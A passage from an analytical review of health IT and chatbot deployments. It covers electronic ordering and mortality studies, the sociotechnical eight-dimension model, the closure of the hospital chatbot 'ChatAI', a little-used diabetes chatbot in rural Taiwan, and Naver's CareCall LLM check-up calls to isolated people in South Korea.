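All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Han and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect, though the increase remained when they compared matched five-month periods to check for seasonal effects. Friedman (2010) reports that Stanford was also changing its intensive care staffing, starting a nursing residency, and setting up rapid response teams. The researchers compared Stanford's deaths with the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals, which accounts for general progress in children's medicine but not for other improvements at Stanford.

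The three studies also cover different patients. Stanford's rate covers the whole hospital, so a rise in deaths among transferred children might not show in it, because such children may be a small share of all patients. The fairest comparison with Pittsburgh is therefore Seattle's 284 transferred children. Their published death rates correspond to 12 deaths among 125 children before the switch and 10 among 159 after it. From these counts, the odds of death after the switch were about 0.6 times the odds before it (95 percent interval roughly 0.3 to 1.5). The equivalent unadjusted figure for Pittsburgh is 2.4. Seattle's numbers are too small to establish an improvement, but they make an increase as large as Pittsburgh's unlikely.

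The difference between the two hospitals was therefore probably not due to chance, but something other than the rollout could explain it. Seattle's transferred children were all in intensive care and had a death rate more than three times Pittsburgh's even before the switch. A half-hour delay may matter more for some of these children than for others.

The software also differed between the two hospitals. Longhurst says that Stanford customised Cerner's product "a tremendous amount", and Seattle built its own order sets. In the eight-dimension model, order sets are clinical content, which is part of the technology, while the closed pharmacy falls under internal organisation and the nurse's activation step under workflow. Because both the technology and its context differed, the comparison is weak evidence for the popular claim that context matters more than technology. It fits better with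 Sittig and Singh's complaint that "technology" is too coarse a category. A hospital that buys the same product as its neighbour still has to decide what to put in it. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, found that local configuration of record systems had introduced risks that the organisations had not recognised.

Longhurst goes further, saying "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". He cites a test of order-entry systems at more than 60 hospitals, in which the ability to prevent medication errors varied widely and the best performers had different vendors. But the Institute of Medicine describes a study of 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions in which error rates ranged from 5.1 to 37.5 percent across prescribing systems. This suggests that a hospital's choice of product also matters.

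In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts discussed the Pittsburgh and Seattle results. They called the studies "almost non-comparable" but concluded that success often depends more on the organisation than on a specific technology. Two studies that are so hard to compare are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true.

Seattle's preparation is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Its staff identified likely causes of harm in Pittsburgh, addressed them before their own launch, and then saw no rise in deaths. This is closer to a prediction than to an explanation made afterwards, and a sociotechnical approach ought to make such predictions possible. But Seattle made all its changes together, so their effects can't be separated. Perhaps the order sets accounted for all the benefit, or perhaps Seattle would have been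 safe without any of these precautions. Finding out would require several hospitals to introduce the same software with different preparations, ideally assigned at random.

Results from other hospitals suggest that Pittsburgh was unusual. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, by Keene and colleagues, found no change in mortality among 1,291 children in intensive care. Keene's team credited careful preparation, tailoring to each unit and extensive technical support. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, by Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), also found no change in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review of 54 studies, found significantly lower mortality in 23, no significant effect in 29 and significantly higher mortality in two. Differences in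 context could explain this spread, but so could differences in study size, since small studies often miss real effects.

The Pittsburgh case can't serve as an independent test of the eight-dimension model either. Sittig already knew about the case when he and Singh published the model, so we would expect the model to be able to describe it. With Ash and colleagues, he had written *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"* (2006), a response to the report by Han's team.

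### The eight dimensions in English hospitals and a nursing home

In *Exploring the sociotechnical intersection of patient safety and electronic health record implementation*, Meeks, Takian and colleagues (2013) used the finished sociotechnical model to reanalyse interviews from an earlier 30-month study of 12 English hospitals that were introducing electronic records. They found risks in the technology itself, in how it interacted with its surroundings and in unsafe ways of using it.

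They combined the eight dimensions with a second model, also by Sittig and Singh, that divides safety work into three phases. A hospital first makes sure the software works safely, then checks whether staff use it safely, and eventually uses the records to detect dangers in care. The interviews supported the idea that the hazards and the safety work change as a hospital moves through these phases. The phases add a sense of timing to the eight dimensions, which don't show which problems to expect in the first week and which in the second year.

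Meeks and colleagues claim only "face validity" for the two models, meaning that the categories seem sensible when people apply them to real material. Sittig and Singh were among the co-authors. The team did not predict which hospitals would have which problems, so the study shows that the model can organise what hospital staff say about safety. It does not show whether a hospital that used the model beforehand would have fewer accidents.

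The same limitation is more severe in *Understanding critical barriers to implementing a clinical information system* (Or, Dohan and Tan, 2014), which is based on 12 field observations and 18 interviews in a Hong Kong nursing home. An earlier abstract, *What Makes the Implementation of Clinical Information Systems Difficult in Nursing Homes?*, appears to draw on the same data and adds that the home had abandoned its system.

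The researchers found problems under all eight dimensions and sorted them into three groups. The first concerned the foundations and included too little money, weak technical support, and government regulations that conflicted with what users needed the system to do. The second concerned daily work. The system was slow and unstable, its clinical content was inadequate, it did not fit existing routines, and some staff had little experience with computers. The third was that nobody measured whether the system was effective, so the home had no good way to tell which of the other problems mattered most.

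Or, Dohan and Tan proposed two more dimensions, advocacy and adaptability. Advocacy means the people affected can press for changes to the system, and adaptability means the system can change in response. Planning for both is useful because a care worker's complaint about a slow screen achieves nothing if the supplier can't fix it.

But listing problems in every dimension does not explain why the home gave up its system. Homes that keep their systems may also have slow computers and tight budgets. If the researchers had also studied a home that kept the same system, they could have looked for barriers that only the first home had.

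### Training and satisfaction with record systems

Surveys of clinicians offer much larger samples. *Local Investment in Training Drives Electronic Health Record User Satisfaction* (Longhurst, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used responses from more than 72,000 clinicians. It identified training as the major predictor of a good experience with electronic records and played down differences between products. The survey came from the Arch Collaborative, a group of health organisations that the research firm KLAS brings together, and one of the paper's authors worked for KLAS.

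The word "drives" in their title is too strong for a survey. Good training tends to come with good support and management, so a survey cannot isolate its effect. Doctors' opinions of the system may also affect how they remember the training. For example, a doctor who struggles with the system every day may blame the course. Surveying 72,000 people instead of 720 makes the estimated correlation more precise but fixes neither problem.

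Even if training raises clinicians' satisfaction, patients benefit only if those clinicians also use the record in a way that improves care. A doctor may be happier because training taught her to dismiss alerts quickly, including the occasional one she should have read. Doctors in the survey also associated better training with better care, but this is their opinion, not a count of errors or injuries.

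Studies of training programmes have produced modest results. DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool*, found that training improved clinicians' sense of control over their workload in the record system. Hollister-Meadows, Richesson and colleagues (2021), in *Association between evidence-based training and clinician proficiency in electronic health record use*, found that trained clinicians did better on one measure of how they used the software and on one index defined by the vendor. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it concerns what clinicians did, but it doesn't show whether patients benefited. A stronger study would give extra training to some wards and not others, as researchers have done with AI tools, and then compare medication errors.

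Research on electronic ordering shows that such outcomes can be measured. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled six studies of preventable drug injuries in hospitals and found about half as many with electronic ordering as with paper. Most of the studies in the wider review were before-and-after comparisons, with the weaknesses already described, but they did count harm to patients. A single clinical measure can still mislead. Upperman and colleagues found a significant improvement in adverse drug events after the switch to electronic ordering at the same Pittsburgh hospital where Han and colleagues found more deaths among transferred children.

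## Two chatbots that fell out of use in a hospital and a clinic

A chatbot for hospital staff gets its information from systems that other people in the hospital own and sometimes replace. Yeow and colleagues followed one such chatbot in a public hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia, from a pilot that its users liked to its closure less than 15 months after the full launch. They use the pseudonym "ChatAI" for both the product and the start-up that made it. A second chatbot, for people with diabetes at a rural clinic in Taiwan, was hardly used, although the people who helped design it had been enthusiastic.

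### The pilot and the launch of ChatAI

ChatAI was a retrieval chatbot that ran as a phone app. Doctors and nurses typed a question, and the app searched the hospital's directory, duty rosters, drug lists, laboratory test catalogue and clinical protocols, along with some outside reference services, for the answer.

The hospital set up an innovation centre in 2016 to improve productivity and patient care, and the centre's team tried ChatAI in the emergency department from May 2020 to mid-2021. Doctors had needed 2 to 3 minutes to find out who was on duty. With the app they needed 5 to 10 seconds, which is a useful time saving for someone who has to reach the right specialist several times in a shift.

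Work on a hospital-wide version began in April 2023, and the app went live on 11 December. Managers were not sure that it would make the whole hospital more efficient, so they bought 1,000 licences for the first year and planned to increase to 2,000 in the second if staff used it enough. The hospital had about 6,000 staff, so the first-year licences could cover at most 17 percent of them. Government rules on data security required the team to install the app on a secure cloud, which added a set-up cost and a substantial monthly fee.

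Yeow and colleagues interviewed 16 people between March 2024 and May 2025. Twelve were users (seven doctors, three nurses and two pharmacists), three were on the innovation team and one worked for the company. The researchers deliberately included people who rarely used the app, and they checked the order of events against the minutes of 19 meetings between the team and the company. The first meeting was in May 2024, so the account of the early months depends more on memory. The researchers interviewed nobody from the outside agency that managed the hospital's IT. The agency's decisions did the chatbot considerable harm, and its staff might explain them differently.

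### Why the first users had little use for it

The innovation team gave the first licences to selected senior doctors. Many of them found the app redundant because they could look things up on their office computers. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training and spend the day moving between wards, had no access. Buying a limited number of licences reduced the hospital's financial risk but made it easier to pick the wrong users, whose low use then weakened the case for buying more.

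The app also depended on a representative in each department, either a manager or a clinician, to find, upload and update the department's documents. Representatives did this on top of their existing work and saw no obvious benefit from it. The shortage of licences probably made the job even less attractive, since their updates could help at most one colleague in six.

The pharmacy's drug information caused a different problem. After the hospital introduced shared folders, the pharmacy converted its spreadsheets to PDF files to protect the data it shared there. ChatAI could not extract answers from PDFs, so it replied to questions about a drug by attaching the whole file, which the nurse or doctor then had to open and search on a phone. Converting the files was a sensible way to protect the data, but it took away the speed that was the app's main attraction.

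### What the repair achieved

Few of the selected staff used the app at first, so the innovation team reassigned unused licences to residents, other junior doctors and nurses. The team also ran training workshops, sent emails and put up posters. With the head of the residency programme, they uploaded the residents' handbook so that the app would contain something the new users needed. Licence activations and queries both rose fourfold.

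This is the most encouraging result in the case, but the increase started from a low base. A rise from 50 active users to 200, for example, would be fourfold but still leave 800 of the 1,000 licences idle. Activations and queries grew by about the same factor, so the campaign seems to have brought in more users without making the average user more active.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the rise came from training, because the workshops, posters, handbook and new choice of users were all part of the same campaign. Moving a licence from a doctor who never opened the app to a nurse who wants it raises activations even if nobody learns anything. Holding the first workshops in only half of the departments would have helped separate their effect from that of the other changes.

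An LLM chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital, which could safely handle patients' data, ran during almost the same months as ChatAI but had no fixed number of licences. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months of its records. Any of about 15,800 employees could ask for access. Only 13.6 percent did, and about half of those ever used it, which is 7 percent of all staff. More licences alone might therefore not have increased the use of ChatAI much.

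The Boston team also asked people who had never started using the tool, or had soon stopped, for their reasons. Of the 142 who replied, 51.4 percent said they had not had time to explore it and 21.8 percent could not work out how to use it. Only 5.6 percent wanted better answers. Rader and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to invest in teaching staff, which seems right for the fifth who could not work out how to use the tool. The answers about time are harder to interpret, because people tend to find time for a tool that they expect to save them an hour a day. Those who said they had no time may partly have meant that they did not think the tool was worth it. The hospital had also launched the tool with an education campaign, and only about one in ten of the people surveyed replied.

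### How ChatAI lost its data

The innovation team could choose its users and run workshops, but it had no control over the hospital's other systems or the rules on data. After the launch, the outside IT agency announced that it would have to approve all further hospital data before anyone uploaded it to ChatAI. Department representatives had to fill in a request form each time and wait. The agency could not keep up with the requests, so new information reached the app late. The extra paperwork also made the representatives less willing to send new information.

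The worst loss came around July 2024, when the hospital moved its duty rosters from an old system to a new roster app. ChatAI's users looked up rosters more often than anything else, and the chatbot had taken them directly from the old system. The innovation team and the company asked to connect ChatAI to the new app, but the app had no tool for this, and government rules on approved web domains also prohibited it. ChatAI then had no up-to-date rosters, so many active users could no longer rely on it to find the right person to call and switched to the roster app.

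Meanwhile, some departments had begun to use more of the shared folder system, which the hospital had made mandatory. Staff could open the folders on their phones and attach files to messages to colleagues. Once a department worked this way, its staff had little reason to keep a second copy of their documents in ChatAI, so they stopped using it.

At the end of the first year, the managers had to decide whether to pay for 2,000 licences. The innovation team compared costs and benefits and found that staff were using the app far too little to justify the cost of licences, cloud fees and user support. Other systems already performed some of its functions. The team recommended closing ChatAI, and the hospital shut it down on 28 February 2025.

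More training could not have prevented this, because a workshop in August 2024 on looking up the roster would have taught staff to retrieve out-of-date information. Training in spring could even have become a hazard by teaching residents to trust roster answers that were no longer reliable by summer. Yeow and colleagues report that users moved to the new app, which suggests that many noticed the change. A hospital in this position should still switch off the affected answers or put a warning on them, so that calibrated trust does not depend on each user discovering the fault.

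### Whether better products explain the closure

There is a simpler account of ChatAI's end that needs no sociotechnical model. The hospital acquired better ways to find the same information, and staff used them. What a lookup tool is worth depends on the alternative:

time saved per question = time with the best alternative − time with the chatbot

During the pilot the alternative took 2 to 3 minutes, so the chatbot saved roughly 110 to 175 seconds each time. If the new roster app gave the answer in 20 seconds, ChatAI would save only 10 to 15 seconds, even if its data were current and it were just as fast as before. Few people would keep a second app on their phone for that.

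This explanation fits the senior doctors with office computers and the departments that took up shared folders, and the innovation team's review supports it. It is less convincing for the rosters, because ChatAI lost its roster data at the same time as the rival app arrived. It is therefore unclear whether residents would have preferred to keep asking the chatbot if it had still had the data. Monthly counts of queries by topic and department would help to distinguish the explanations. If roster questions fell sharply in July while questions about drugs held steady, lost data was probably the main cause. A fall in every kind of question, but only in departments that had adopted the folders, would suggest redundancy.

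Hospital managers who blame the product will look for a better chatbot. A more capable one could have read the pharmacy's PDF files, as many current LLM products can, but it would still have waited for the agency's approvals and had no rosters. Yeow and colleagues' advice addresses the roster problem. They recommend finding out during planning which systems the hospital intends to replace, and talking to regulators early and throughout the project.

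The case is weaker as a test of the sociotechnical model, because Yeow and colleagues started using Davis's model only after they began analysing the interviews. Another hospital could test their advice by listing its planned system changes before a launch and predicting which chatbot functions each change would break.

Culture, one of the model's six elements, explained little. Yeow and colleagues tentatively suggest that staff throughout the hospital shared the same work culture. If so, culture could not explain why one department used the app more than another. It might still have lowered use everywhere, but only a comparison with other hospitals could show that. Yeow and colleagues left the category empty, though an analyst determined to fill every category could surely have found a story about hospital culture. This offers some reassurance to critics who complain that these models can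 fit any outcome.

### A diabetes chatbot in rural Taiwan

The staff who gave up ChatAI mostly turned to other software, but at a community clinic in rural Taiwan, the alternative to the chatbot was a person. *When Clinics Meet Chatbots* (Wang and Tseng, 2025) describes a chatbot meant to help the clinic's patients with diabetes self-care, the daily work of managing diet, medicines and blood sugar. The designers developed it through co-design, in which the people concerned help to shape a tool before it is built. Enthusiasm was high at that stage, but patients hardly engaged with the chatbot during two months of use.

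Wang and Tseng sort the reasons using the technology-organisation-environment scheme. The technological barrier was that the clinic lacked the digital infrastructure to supply the chatbot with patients' data, so people had to enter it by hand. That work grows with the number of patients, because personal advice requires recent information about each one. If entry takes four minutes per patient each week, a small trial with 15 patients needs one hour a week, which is manageable. With 300 patients, it takes 20 hours, and the clinic would have to hire someone to do it.

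The organisational barrier was the extra work for clinic staff, who had to fit the chatbot into their existing routines. ChatAI's department representatives had faced much the same problem. The environmental barrier was that patients saw little value in asking a chatbot, because they trusted the clinic's staff and could easily see them in person. The hospital had no equivalent barrier.

Patients' trust in the staff therefore reduced their need for the chatbot, whereas people planning a rollout usually worry that patients will not trust the tool. A survey that asked only about trust in AI would have missed this. The scheme's headings don't make it easy to see either, because they concern an organisation's decision to adopt, and here the clinic had adopted the chatbot but its patients had not. The patients' relationship with the staff came under "environment", where a manager might expect to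 read about regulations or competitors.

Low use may not have hurt these patients, since someone who can ask a trusted nurse the same question that afternoon loses little by ignoring a chatbot. Two months of minimal use also cannot show whether regular use would have improved anyone's blood sugar. The clinic may have been the wrong place for this tool, and if so, it would have been best to find that out before building it.

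All three barriers were present at once, so the case cannot show which mattered most. If the environmental explanation is right, the same chatbot should attract more use in a district where patients wait weeks for an appointment. If patients there ignored it too, trust and easy access would look less important, and the data entry or the chatbot itself would seem a more likely cause.

### Why co-design did not predict use

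*From Pilot to Practice* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) reviews pilots of apps and chatbots for patients at four American health systems. At one of them, Baystate Health, patients helped to revise the wording and tone of text messages about blood pressure and medicines, and patients in the pilot then responded more positively to the messages. But the researchers found that co-design alone did not keep patients engaged. People in a workshop can say which of two messages they prefer, but they are less able to predict whether they will still want to answer either one two months later.

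They may also be too polite to say that they don't want the tool. Wang and Tseng (2026), in *A Two-Phase Asynchronous-Synchronous Online Co-Design Method for Facilitating Multistakeholder Participation*, warn that the authority of health professionals can affect whose views count in a live workshop. They tried a different procedure for an HIV-prevention chatbot with two clients and two staff members who support such clients. Participants first commented on sample conversations in writing, and the researchers turned the comments into anonymous questions for a later discussion. One client wanted the chatbot to refuse emotional conversations, while a staff member rewrote its replies to make them warmer. A study of four people cannot show that the procedure gives more honest answers, but the procedure does let a patient disagree with a professional before having to do so face to face. Deference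 could have inflated the enthusiasm at the diabetes clinic.

A more direct check would be to ask patients what they did the last time they had a question about their diabetes. If most phoned the clinic and got an answer the same day, the designers would have strong evidence against building the chatbot.

### How failure with patients differs from failure with staff

An employer can get staff to use a tool in ways that a clinic cannot use with patients. The hospital in Southeast Asia made its shared folders mandatory, and it could have paid staff to attend training. It could also take an idle licence from a senior doctor and give it to a resident, a step that probably did much to raise ChatAI's use. A diabetes clinic cannot replace patients who ignore its chatbot with keener ones, because those who ignore it may most need help.

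Patients also have to fit the tool into their daily lives. Lee, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *From pilots to platforms*, argue that when people with chronic illness don't use a tool, it is often because the tool poorly matches how they manage their illness every day, and that it is a mistake to call this resistance. In the studies they draw on, patients weigh the reassurance a tool gives against the work of entering data and dealing with technical faults. Patients with kidney disease sometimes cared more about a program's educational material than about the tracking functions its developers emphasised. Lee and colleagues selected these studies to support an argument and did not search for all the relevant evidence, but their point fits the Taiwanese case well. A person who has managed diabetes for 20 years already has a routine, so a chatbot that adds a step to it needs to offer a benefit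 in return.

Patients often want a reply from a person. In the American pilots, patients told Dullabh and colleagues that sending in readings felt worthwhile only when their care team responded. They also wanted help with getting started and with technical problems. All of this is work for the staff. At some sites the software gave no automatic alerts, so clinicians had to look through the data by hand, and they contacted patients themselves by phone or message. If busy staff stop replying, patients have less reason to continue, so an apparent lack of interest among patients may have started with the clinic's workload.

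A few patients in these pilots strongly preferred to deal directly with clinicians they knew well, which resembles what happened in Taiwan. Since so few did, good relationships alone may not explain why almost nobody used the diabetes chatbot. But the evidence is thin, because the pilots at each site included interviews or usability tests with at most a handful of patients, and only five tried the one chatbot that ran on an LLM.

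Dullabh and colleagues, who include Sittig, propose adding patients' "lifeflows", the daily routines into which a tool has to fit, to the eight-dimension model. The original workflow dimension concerns the work of staff. A team planning a diabetes chatbot would do well to map both a nurse's shift and patients' routines, including when they measure their blood sugar, who cooks for them and whom they call when a reading worries them.

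### Why a successful pilot may not scale

The emergency department pilot in 2020 and 2021 showed only that ChatAI helped emergency doctors find information faster than the hospital's existing systems did. That result was out of date by the launch two and a half years later, because the hospital had a new electronic record and shared folders, and the first licences went to doctors with different needs.

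Expanding a tool also changes the work of maintaining it. In one department, a few people who probably know the users can keep a small set of documents current, but a whole hospital needs a representative in every department, and many of them will never meet the people who depend on their uploads. Pilots also tend to receive extra attention from the team running them. Managers usually expand the pilots with the best results, and some of those results were partly due to luck, so a typical expansion is likely to do somewhat worse than its pilot even if nothing else changes.

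The problem also affected a national programme, the AI Lab of England's National Health Service, which began in 2019 with £250 million. *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* (Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the lab using interviews with 85 people and a review of 1,021 documents. Many projects had no clear route from a pilot to routine use, because funding favoured early research and several public bodies shared responsibility for what came next. An adviser to the programme called scale "an afterthought". One supplier kept its product running free of charge at its pilot hospitals after the project ended, because there was no commercial agreement under which they could buy it. Another said its prediction tool was not tried in cancer and kidney clinics that had little or no data for it.

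Mozaffar and colleagues group such obstacles into four mechanisms that reinforce one another: broken routes from pilot to use, divided governance, organisations that add AI without redesigning their services, and mismatched incentives for suppliers and buyers. The grouping is plausible, but it is based on participants' accounts of what was holding projects back. The researchers did not compare projects that spread with similar ones that stalled, so they cannot say which mechanism matters most. They mostly studied tools for diagnosis and prediction, whose problems may differ from those of chatbots.

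Suppliers in the English programme were frustrated that each hospital wanted to repeat the evaluation. ChatAI suggests the hospitals have a point, since a good result in one department did not carry over to the rest of the same building. Repeating every test would still waste money. A hospital could accept another's evidence on whether the software works as designed and focus on what differs locally: who would use the tool, who would maintain its data, which approvals it needs and what staff already use instead.

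Some pilots do lead to wide use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that a hospital built into its electronic record, piloted, and then extended to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025 it had 1,028 users, of whom 561 used it at least once a week after first trying it. At the Cleveland Clinic, more than 4,000 clinicians, about 80 percent of those in outpatient care, started using an AI scribe within four months. The scribe drafts the clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were still using it in 70 percent of eligible visits after a year. That figure leaves out anyone who stopped before reaching 50 uses.

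Both tools get much of their information from work that staff do anyway, such as keeping the record or talking to the patient. Neither depends on a representative in each department to upload documents, whereas ChatAI did. This may be part of the reason they spread, but a scribe also saves its user some writing at every visit, which is a greater benefit than looking up a roster. The assistant in the electronic record has yet to show sustained use, since its figures cover only about five months and ChatAI did not lose its rosters until its seventh month.

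## AI check-up calls to older people living alone in South Korea

The diabetes patients in rural Taiwan ignored their chatbot partly because they could easily talk to the clinic's staff. Naver, a South Korean internet company, designed its CareCall service for people who have few others to talk to. An LLM phones them once or twice a week and chats for a few minutes. Staff check the results and step in if something seems wrong. Users need only a phone, not an app. Local governments have adopted the service quickly since 2021, well ahead of any good evidence that it helps.

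### How a call works

CareCall began as a scripted program during the COVID-19 pandemic. *CareCall* (2020), a paper on that first version, describes automated calls twice a day to people who had been in contact with a patient, with yes-or-no questions about their symptoms. According to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’*, a New York Times report from 2026, welfare officials had been phoning isolated older people themselves but had too many to call, so they asked Naver for a version that could hold a conversation.

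*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the LLM version, which started in a district of Busan in November 2021. Its LLM learned from Korean blogs, forums and news articles and could move a conversation to almost any topic, so the developers guide it with examples. They wrote a small set of sample dialogues, had a model generate many more and paid crowdworkers to correct the errors. Each time the person finishes speaking, the software gives the LLM 20 relevant samples and the conversation so far, and the LLM writes the next line. The developers also trained the LLM to make certain lines less likely, such as an offer to phone the person's daughter, which CareCall cannot do.

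After the call, other software marks the person's meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also raises an alert for emergency signs, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. A human operator sees the results on a web page, listens to recordings and phones anyone who seems unwell. If the person doesn't pick up, CareCall tries up to three times and then reports the missed call to the institution in charge, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

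The operators are therefore as much a part of the system as the LLM, and they account for much of its cost. For a pilot with 301 people in 2022, the city of Seoul hired 14 part-time operators. The operators Jo and colleagues interviewed worked 16 hours a week. If all 14 did, the city paid for about 45 minutes of staff time per person per week, alongside two automated conversations of 2 to 3 minutes each. One operator said that phoning everyone herself would have been exhausting, because calls between people can go on for half an hour. The 45 minutes is a quarter less than two half-hour calls a week would take, but more than four times as long as two five-minute calls.

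### What open conversation did for different groups

Jo and colleagues watched workshops with 14 users and interviewed five users, five operators and ten developers. They count 34 people, but may have counted the five interviewed users twice, since they recruited them at the workshops. By May 2022, 20 of the country's 226 municipalities had CareCall. Most gave it to older people, but Seoul chose people in their 40s to 60s who lived alone, because that age group had the highest proportion of solitary deaths. The users in the study were in their 50s and 60s, and most were men. They had answered nearly all their calls for two months, so the study leaves out people who had stopped answering. Two of the four researchers worked at Naver and a third was an intern there.

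These users liked having company and being free to talk about anything. One man told the chatbot that he was drawing and was delighted when it replied that it wanted to learn too. Some users found the calls easier than talking to people because they didn't have to worry about the chatbot's feelings. One participant with depression felt uncomfortable turning down friends' dinner invitations, and another felt sorry for the busy health officer who had to phone at the weekend.

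The operators learned things from the open conversations that yes-or-no answers would have left out. They found out which users had jobs and friends and which spent most of the day in bed, and gave more attention to the second group. Two operators learned from the calls that users had been in hospital, and phoned to ask how they were.

In open conversation, people also made requests that nobody had planned for, telling the chatbot they needed lunch deliveries, a refrigerator repair, money for treatment or someone to go with them to the doctor. The operators in Seoul worked outside the social services department, so they could only sympathise and pass the request on. In some other municipalities, welfare officers monitored the calls as part of their regular job and could sign users up for free lunch boxes if they needed food. The software was the same, so the difference probably came from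 what the people reading the logs were authorised to do, though this comparison rests on the recollections of a few interviewees.

Some municipalities asked Naver to have the chatbot check whether people had taken their medicines, or go through a dementia screening questionnaire. A scripted chatbot can ask the same question in every call, but CareCall's developers could only add training examples that made a question more likely, and they told the municipalities that they could not guarantee it would be asked. They had similar trouble adapting the calls to different ages. A remark that backache comes with age might suit someone of 75 but sounds odd to someone of 45, and writing new sample dialogues for each group would have meant starting almost from scratch.

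Many users also wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and call an ambulance. The developers decided against this because the software might miss an emergency they had promised to catch. Even with perfect detection, a person who collapsed just after one of the two weekly calls might wait three or four days for the next. Calibrated trust in this service therefore means enjoying the calls while keeping another way to get help.

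The developers' lack of control over the LLM was partly due to the limits of LLMs at the time. Current LLMs follow instructions far more reliably, and a designer can use a short script for the required questions and leave the rest of the call open. CareCall now mixes free conversation with calls for a set purpose, such as disaster information, according to Naver's *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), a report on the social value of the service. Hospitals use it to remind older patients about their medicines. The requests for lunch boxes are harder to solve with a better LLM, because someone would still have to deliver the food, and a more sympathetic chatbot might well receive more of these requests.

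### Adding a memory

The first LLM version of CareCall kept no information from one call to the next. It repeatedly asked users whether they had exercised, even those with back pain so severe that they could barely walk. Some users said that after weeks of calls they still felt they were talking to a stranger. Operators had surveyed users about their health before the calls began, but the chatbot did not use the answers.

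Naver added a memory feature to the chatbot in late summer 2022. At the end of each call, an LLM summarises what the person said about health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. The software updates the stored summary and includes it in the input for the next call, so the chatbot can ask whether last week's backache is better.

*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,252 calls to 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the one without, along with interviews with nine people who had the memory. Users with the memory gave more detail about their health, and their reactions often became more positive as the chatbot referred to earlier calls more frequently. But some users with long-term illnesses lost interest when the chatbot kept returning to the same condition, and some were uneasy about a machine remembering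 sensitive facts.

The two groups came from the live service, so they may have differed in more than the memory feature. Greater openness also helps people only if an operator acts on what they disclose. A municipality that turns on the memory feature without giving its operators more time may collect more worrying details than they can follow up on.

### Growth, rescues and errors

CareCall had about 6,000 users in October 2022. Kang and colleagues report that 140 institutions were using it for approximately 30,000 people by March 2025. The Star reports that it had tens of thousands of older users in 2026, some of whom know it as Talking Buddy. In *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지* (November 2026), 유 reported that Naver had separated the phone service from its other business and was extending its work with partners into dementia prevention.

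The Star describes some rescues that followed the calls. In late 2024 the chatbot phoned Chung Yun-hee, a woman in her seventies, while she was vomiting in her bathroom. She managed only a few words before hanging up. The software alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for a hernia. In another case, a woman with mild dementia wandered off and got lost, and officials found her because she answered her scheduled call. Social workers credit the service with flagging hundreds of emergencies.

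These cases show that the whole chain, from the call to the person who sends help, can work. Nobody has published a count of the emergencies that the calls missed, so the chain's failure rate is unknown. It is also unclear how many of these people would have got help without the calls. Chung might have phoned for an ambulance an hour later, but the woman who was lost might not have been able to explain where she was.

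It is also easier to give examples of the chatbot's errors than to count them. The chatbot sometimes cuts people off in mid-sentence, and a loud television can confuse it. It once offered to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. Developers were already trying to prevent such promises in 2022. An older person who says "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" may be speaking figuratively, and staff who follow up often find the person cheerful.

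False alarms take up staff time even when they do no other harm. If 30,000 people receive one call a week and the software wrongly raises an alert in 1 percent of calls, staff have 300 false alarms to check each week, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Naver could make the software less sensitive, but it would miss more people who are in danger. A municipality that expects the calls to replace staff would be tempted to make that change.

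CareCall is one of several such services in South Korea. SK Telecom offers check-up calls and smart speakers under the name NUGU. NHN's Waplat had agreements with 23 local governments and planned to reach about 40 in 2026, according to DigitalToday's *NHN Waplat steps up AI daily living support service expansion*. 구 (2026), in *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들*, reports that 124 local governments use a soft doll with built-in conversational AI. Because a doll that sits in the living room all day offers a different kind of company from a two-minute phone call, a good result for one does not show that the other works.

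In March 2026 the state housing company LH announced that it would extend AI check-up calls to older public housing tenants across the country, The Asia Business Daily reported in *LH to Expand Nationwide AI Care Call Service for Elderly Residents*. LH had tried the calls with 1,200 tenants in Incheon and judged them efficient. It expected the number of people served to rise from around 4,700 to as many as 8,000 within the year. LH did not name the supplier in the announcement. It said that tenants at high risk would receive the calls in addition to their existing home visits, which is a sensible precaution given how little evidence there is for the service.

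Public bodies tend to announce how much of the service they have delivered. Gyeonggi Province started weekly calls with Naver in June 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do, 5,900 Consultations in 2 Months for AI Elderly Companion Service* gives the province's count of 5,900 calls to 644 people in the first two months. That is about nine calls each, which roughly matches a weekly schedule and suggests that the calls were made on time.

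### Who answers, and who says little

The best information on how many people the calls reach comes from Jeongeup, a rural area with many older people and few carers. Choi, Khor and colleagues (2026), in *Who is left behind?*, followed 2,990 people there who had agreed to receive CareCall. Their average age was 78, and 36 percent lived alone. Each received 12 or 13 calls over three months, and about 335 people (11.2 percent) never answered one.

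People with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday activities were more likely to be in this group, although they are among the people such a service most needs to reach. Choi and colleagues did not establish why. Some people may move too slowly to reach the phone in time, and a longer ring would help them. Others may distrust unknown numbers and might need a visit from someone they know.

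People who lived alone answered more calls, as did those with more symptoms of depression. Frequent contact with family and friends made no clear difference. Together with the results on income and disability, these findings suggest that the calls are better suited to lonely people who can manage a phone than to the frailest.

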